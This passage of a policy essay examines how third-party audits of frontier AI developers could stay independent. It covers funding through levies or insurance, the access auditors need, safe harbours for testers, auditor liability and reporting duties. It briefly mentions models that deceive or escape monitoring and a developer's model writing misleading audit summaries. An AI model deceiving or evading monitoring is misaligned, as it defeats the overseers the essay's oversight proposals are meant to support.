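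The PIP case shows that what an examiner finds depends heavily on what the rules require. A certifier could follow the old procedure, miss the fraud and have a respectable defence in court. An Illinois auditor who reads the documents a developer supplies, on the developer's premises, would be in a similar position. For an AI auditor, the equivalent of opening an implant would be choosing which logs to examine, picking a version of the model without notice, or rerunning a test the developer says it has passed.

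### Dependence without a fee

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes that few outside organisations can conduct rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. These evaluators also have few possible clients. One that falls out with any of the half a dozen frontier developers loses a large part of its market, whereas an accounting firm with a thousand clients would hardly notice losing one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a market with few auditors can encourage good work, because each firm has a reputation to protect. They add that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight.

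METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees from the developers they assess. They still depend on those developers for access to unreleased models, conversations with staff, and computing credits. A developer that dislikes a report can answer questions more slowly or invite a different evaluator next time. METR has admitted that good relations with companies affected what it put in its 2026 industry report, which shows that this pressure works even when developers pay no fees.

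Free computing from a developer can affect an evaluator's independence as much as a fee. If a test needs computing that costs $500,000 at list price and the developer supplies it free, an evaluator with a budget of a few million dollars cannot easily replace that support. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the funding of independent assessors brittle and warns that small organisations can become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

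Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), interviewed people in the trade for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* and reports that many commercial evaluators also do business with companies whose systems they might evaluate. One interviewee, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, considers it "nearly impossible" to be a purely independent evaluator at present. Another, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, thinks people will always suspect an auditor paid by its client, and looks to accreditors to keep such firms honest.

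People also move between auditors and the companies they audit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. Such moves give evaluators knowledge that would be hard to get otherwise, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

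Sarbanes-Oxley has a narrow cooling-off rule that bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. A similar rule for AI could cover the people who lead an audit and leave junior researchers free to move. Few people can do this work, and a long ban on everyone would exclude many of them.

### Who could pay

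| Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, which chooses the auditor | Needs no new institution | Cheap, quick and lenient auditors win business |
| All developers, through a levy | No auditor depends on one client | Somebody must run the fund, set fees and assign auditors |
| An insurer | The payer loses money if the audit misses a fault | The insurer has little reason to care about harm its policy does not cover |
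| The government | The payer has no product to sell | Small budgets, low salaries and political pressure |

Supporters of IVOs generally accept that the developer will choose and pay its IVO. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the July version of the FRONTIER AI Act, expects competition to reward good examiners. He writes that no developer wants an IVO that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. The Commerce Department could also revoke the licence of an IVO that did biased or shoddy work.

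Some of the preferences King lists are worrying. A developer wants a fast and inexpensive examiner whatever the quality, and bears only part of the harm if the examiner misses something. In Gujarat, competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. The threat of losing a licence counteracts this pressure, as long as the department can tell good work from bad.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that letting developers choose their assessors will reproduce the bias behind failures in other industries, even with rules on conflicts of interest. Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, supports that view. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at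 stake.

A levy is closest to the reform that worked in Gujarat. A public body or a non-profit would collect money from every frontier developer, set the fees and assign auditors from an approved list. The cost need not be an obstacle. A rough estimate based on METR's work is that six yearly audits would take 36 people. If each person cost $500,000 a year, the audits would cost $18 million, or $3 million per developer. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

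Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas some AI subjects may have only two or three qualified teams. An auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. A fund could therefore appoint an AI auditor for, say, three years and let the developer object only on specific grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

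AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favors compulsory liability insurance over independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose income depends on pleasing the developer. An insurer that covers a developer's accidents risks its own money, so it has a reason to hire strict examiners and charge careless developers more.

Insurers are not ready for this role, though. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which models their clients use or whether the risk controls their clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built the means to verify clients' precautions. A post from the Institute for Law and AI, written by someone who works for the insurance start-up AIUC, leaves open whether AI insurers will reduce harm or merely protect their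 policyholders with legal manoeuvres.

Insurance also works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident causes $50 billion of damage. The insurer would lose the same $1 billion if precautions had limited the damage to $10 billion, so it gains nothing from those precautions. The law would have to make somebody else responsible for damage above the policy limit, or require the precautions directly.

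Government evaluators have no client to please, but New York City's own reviewers missed most of the faults in the hiring audits, and the UK AI Security Institute had access to one of Anthropic's models for only three days. A mixed arrangement, in which a levy funds the audits and a public body rechecks them, seems more promising than relying on any single payer. The PCAOB already works partly this way. A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers funds its inspections, but each company pays for its own audit.

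### What an auditor has to see

The access an auditor needs follows from the conclusion the auditor wants to state:

- To conclude that a model refuses certain requests, the auditor needs to send prompts to the version in use, with its filters switched on.
- To conclude that a safeguard worked last quarter, the auditor needs the logs from that quarter and a way to check that they are complete.
- To conclude that the board saw a worrying result, the auditor needs minutes and interviews.
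- To conclude that training gave a model no reason to deceive, the auditor needs the training records and preferably the model's weights.

An ordinary customer's access is enough to support only the conclusion about refusals. On this limit, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) cites *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024).

The EU's AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), under draft rules these include the model's weights, the computers that host it, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The institute supports the draft because it would make long legal disputes over the Commission's powers less likely. A developer could hardly argue that access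 was too dangerous for an official evaluator if hundreds of its own staff already had it.

Developers have reason to be careful about giving auditors access, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and every additional person with access is another target for thieves. To reduce these risks, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a company can give different auditors different tiers of access, have them work in a secure "clean room", or limit how long they may look and how much they may retrieve. Brundage and colleagues would let part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

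One proposal is for AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share with auditors directly. This would protect secrets, but if the developer's own model writes the summaries, the auditor would be relying on a system that may be the subject of the audit. Auditors could reduce this risk by checking a random selection of summaries against the originals.

Gomez and colleagues mainly discuss internal auditors, who work for the company and report to its board. They can see more with less risk of leaks, but outsiders have less reason to believe them. Internal and outside auditors can help each other. An internal team can keep complete records all year, and an outside auditor can then test a sample of them instead of compiling all the records from scratch.

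### Protecting people who test without an invitation

People outside the company find many faults by looking for them. But a researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards may violate its terms of service and lose their account, or face a claim under computer intrusion laws. A customer may have signed a contract that forbids testing altogether, as one law school nearly did.

Stanford HAI's workshop report, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, records broad support among the speakers for legal and technical "safe harbors". A legal safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, and a technical one keeps the company from closing their accounts. Testers need both, because losing their accounts would stop a study even if nobody sued them.

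The protection needs limits so that thieves cannot pass off break-ins as research. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors and researchers who follow established good practice, and would not leave victims with nobody to hold responsible. A rule might, for example, require testers to use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone and tell the developer about a dangerous fault before publishing it.

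NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* notes that a safe harbour can protect either an AI company or an independent researcher. A safe harbour for researchers makes it easier to find faults in AI systems, while one for companies reduces what a developer may have to pay for those faults.

### Making auditors pay for mistakes

Suppose that a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a superficial one and lowers the chance of missing a serious fault from 10% to 2%. If the auditor has to pay damages D for a fault it negligently missed, the extra work saves it, on average:

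(0.10 − 0.02) × D = 0.08 × D

The thorough audit pays for itself once the damages, D, exceed $12.5 million. If the contract caps the auditor's liability at $5 million, the extra work saves only $400,000, and an auditor who cared only about money would skip it. Real auditors also care about their reputations and the truth, but a low cap still reduces the financial penalty for carelessness.

Under unlimited liability, an evaluator could owe billions of dollars after a frontier AI accident, but most evaluators are small. An organisation with $20 million can lose no more than that, so the threat of a $5 billion claim makes it no more careful than the threat of a $20 million one. It may also decline the work. Fathom reports that it is almost entirely unsettled whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system pays when an approved system causes harm, and that this uncertainty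 discourages evaluators from entering the market. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, wants specialised insurance for the profession.

A workable rule would make auditors liable for negligence, up to an amount they can insure, and specify what a careful audit includes. The specification matters most, because without agreed standards a court would have to decide after an accident how many attacks a red team should have tried. A standard that set the minimum would make it much easier for an auditor to show that the audit was careful, or for a victim to show that it wasn't.

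### When a certificate protects the developer

Some bills offer developers legal protection in return for verification. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a proposal by Fathom that would give a verified developer a "rebuttable presumption" that it had met a heightened standard of care. Normally, an injured person who sues for negligence has to show that the developer was careless. Under the presumption, the court would start by assuming that a verified developer had been especially careful, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise, often with evidence that only the developer holds.

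Supporters reasonably argue that because verification is voluntary under such proposals, developers need some reason to submit to it. A promise of more predictable lawsuits costs the state nothing and may draw in companies that would otherwise avoid scrutiny.

Reducing damages for developers who pass verification makes a lenient examiner more valuable to them. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages over several years, and verification would halve that sum. The certificate is worth $50 million to the developer whatever the examiner found, and the developer chooses the examiner. Auditors in Gujarat gave false reports for far less, a few hundred dollars.

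The Institute for Law and AI (2025), in its comments on a draft report by California's working group on frontier AI models, argues for keeping developers liable, because what a developer may have to pay grows automatically with the risk it creates. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which often knows best which ones are worth their cost. Developers and their business customers could still divide the risk by contract, but the right to sue matters most for bystanders, who have no contract with the developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

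California's SB 813 shows that protecting AI developers from liability is contested. According to AI Frontiers, the bill would have let developers earn a shield from tort liability (claims for injury or damage), but it failed in the 2026 session. Kalkar and colleagues report that it passed in September as a voluntary scheme for designating examiners. The two sources may be describing different versions of the bill.

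Connecticut gives developers a weaker form of protection. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot scheme that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. Under the scheme, a developer may present its verification in court only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the verification's scope. The developer may not use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the examiner or ignored a correction the examiner required.

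This arrangement is fairer because a court can weigh the certificate like other evidence and ask how good the examination was. Its weakness is that each examiner applying to join the pilot proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, along with the measurements and targets. State officials have to approve these choices, but if they approve a lenient definition, it would later help a developer in court.

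### After the finding

Someone has to act on an auditor's findings. The regulator in Gujarat already punished the worst polluters, so accurate reports had an effect as soon as they arrived. King describes a useful provision in the July version of the FRONTIER AI Act. Every six months, the examiner would send its assessment to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording before officials saw it.

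That version would have required the full assessment only from companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers would have needed only an auditor's confirmation that they followed their own published framework. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before it had any revenue, and so avoid the full assessment.

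Some audit findings are too urgent to wait six months. Since 1995, American financial auditors who find illegal acts by a client have had to tell its managers and board. If the company neither deals with a serious case nor informs the Securities and Exchange Commission, the auditor must inform the Commission. An AI auditor could have a similar duty for a list of urgent findings, such as stolen model weights or a model that has escaped monitoring. The duty would need to override confidentiality agreements, and the list would need to be short enough that developers did not hide ordinary problems from their auditors.

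Audits should be repeated after changes as well as on a fixed schedule, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a developer releasing models at that rate would release three between yearly audits. They judge that findings about security and monitoring systems stay valid longer than findings about a model's behaviour, but not as long as findings about how the company makes decisions.

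Connecticut requires examiners in its pilot to reassess a verified model after a material change and to suspend the verification if necessary. Material changes include a change in the training data and a new setting or purpose. A model verified for summarising medical notes would need to be reassessed before a hospital used it to recommend treatment, even if nobody had altered the model.

Connecticut's consumer protection commissioner may remove an examiner if a model the examiner verified causes the kind of harm the verification was meant to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the examiner's methods. Fathom praises the July federal bill for including a similar power to revoke licences.

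The power to remove an auditor would be difficult to use with so few of them. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, which has given regulators reason to avoid destroying another. If only three organisations could test models for biological risks and a state removed one, the other two might not have time to take over its work. Regulators will need smaller penalties that they can actually impose, such as fines, a ban on new clients, or having a second team repeat a suspect audit at the first auditor's expense.
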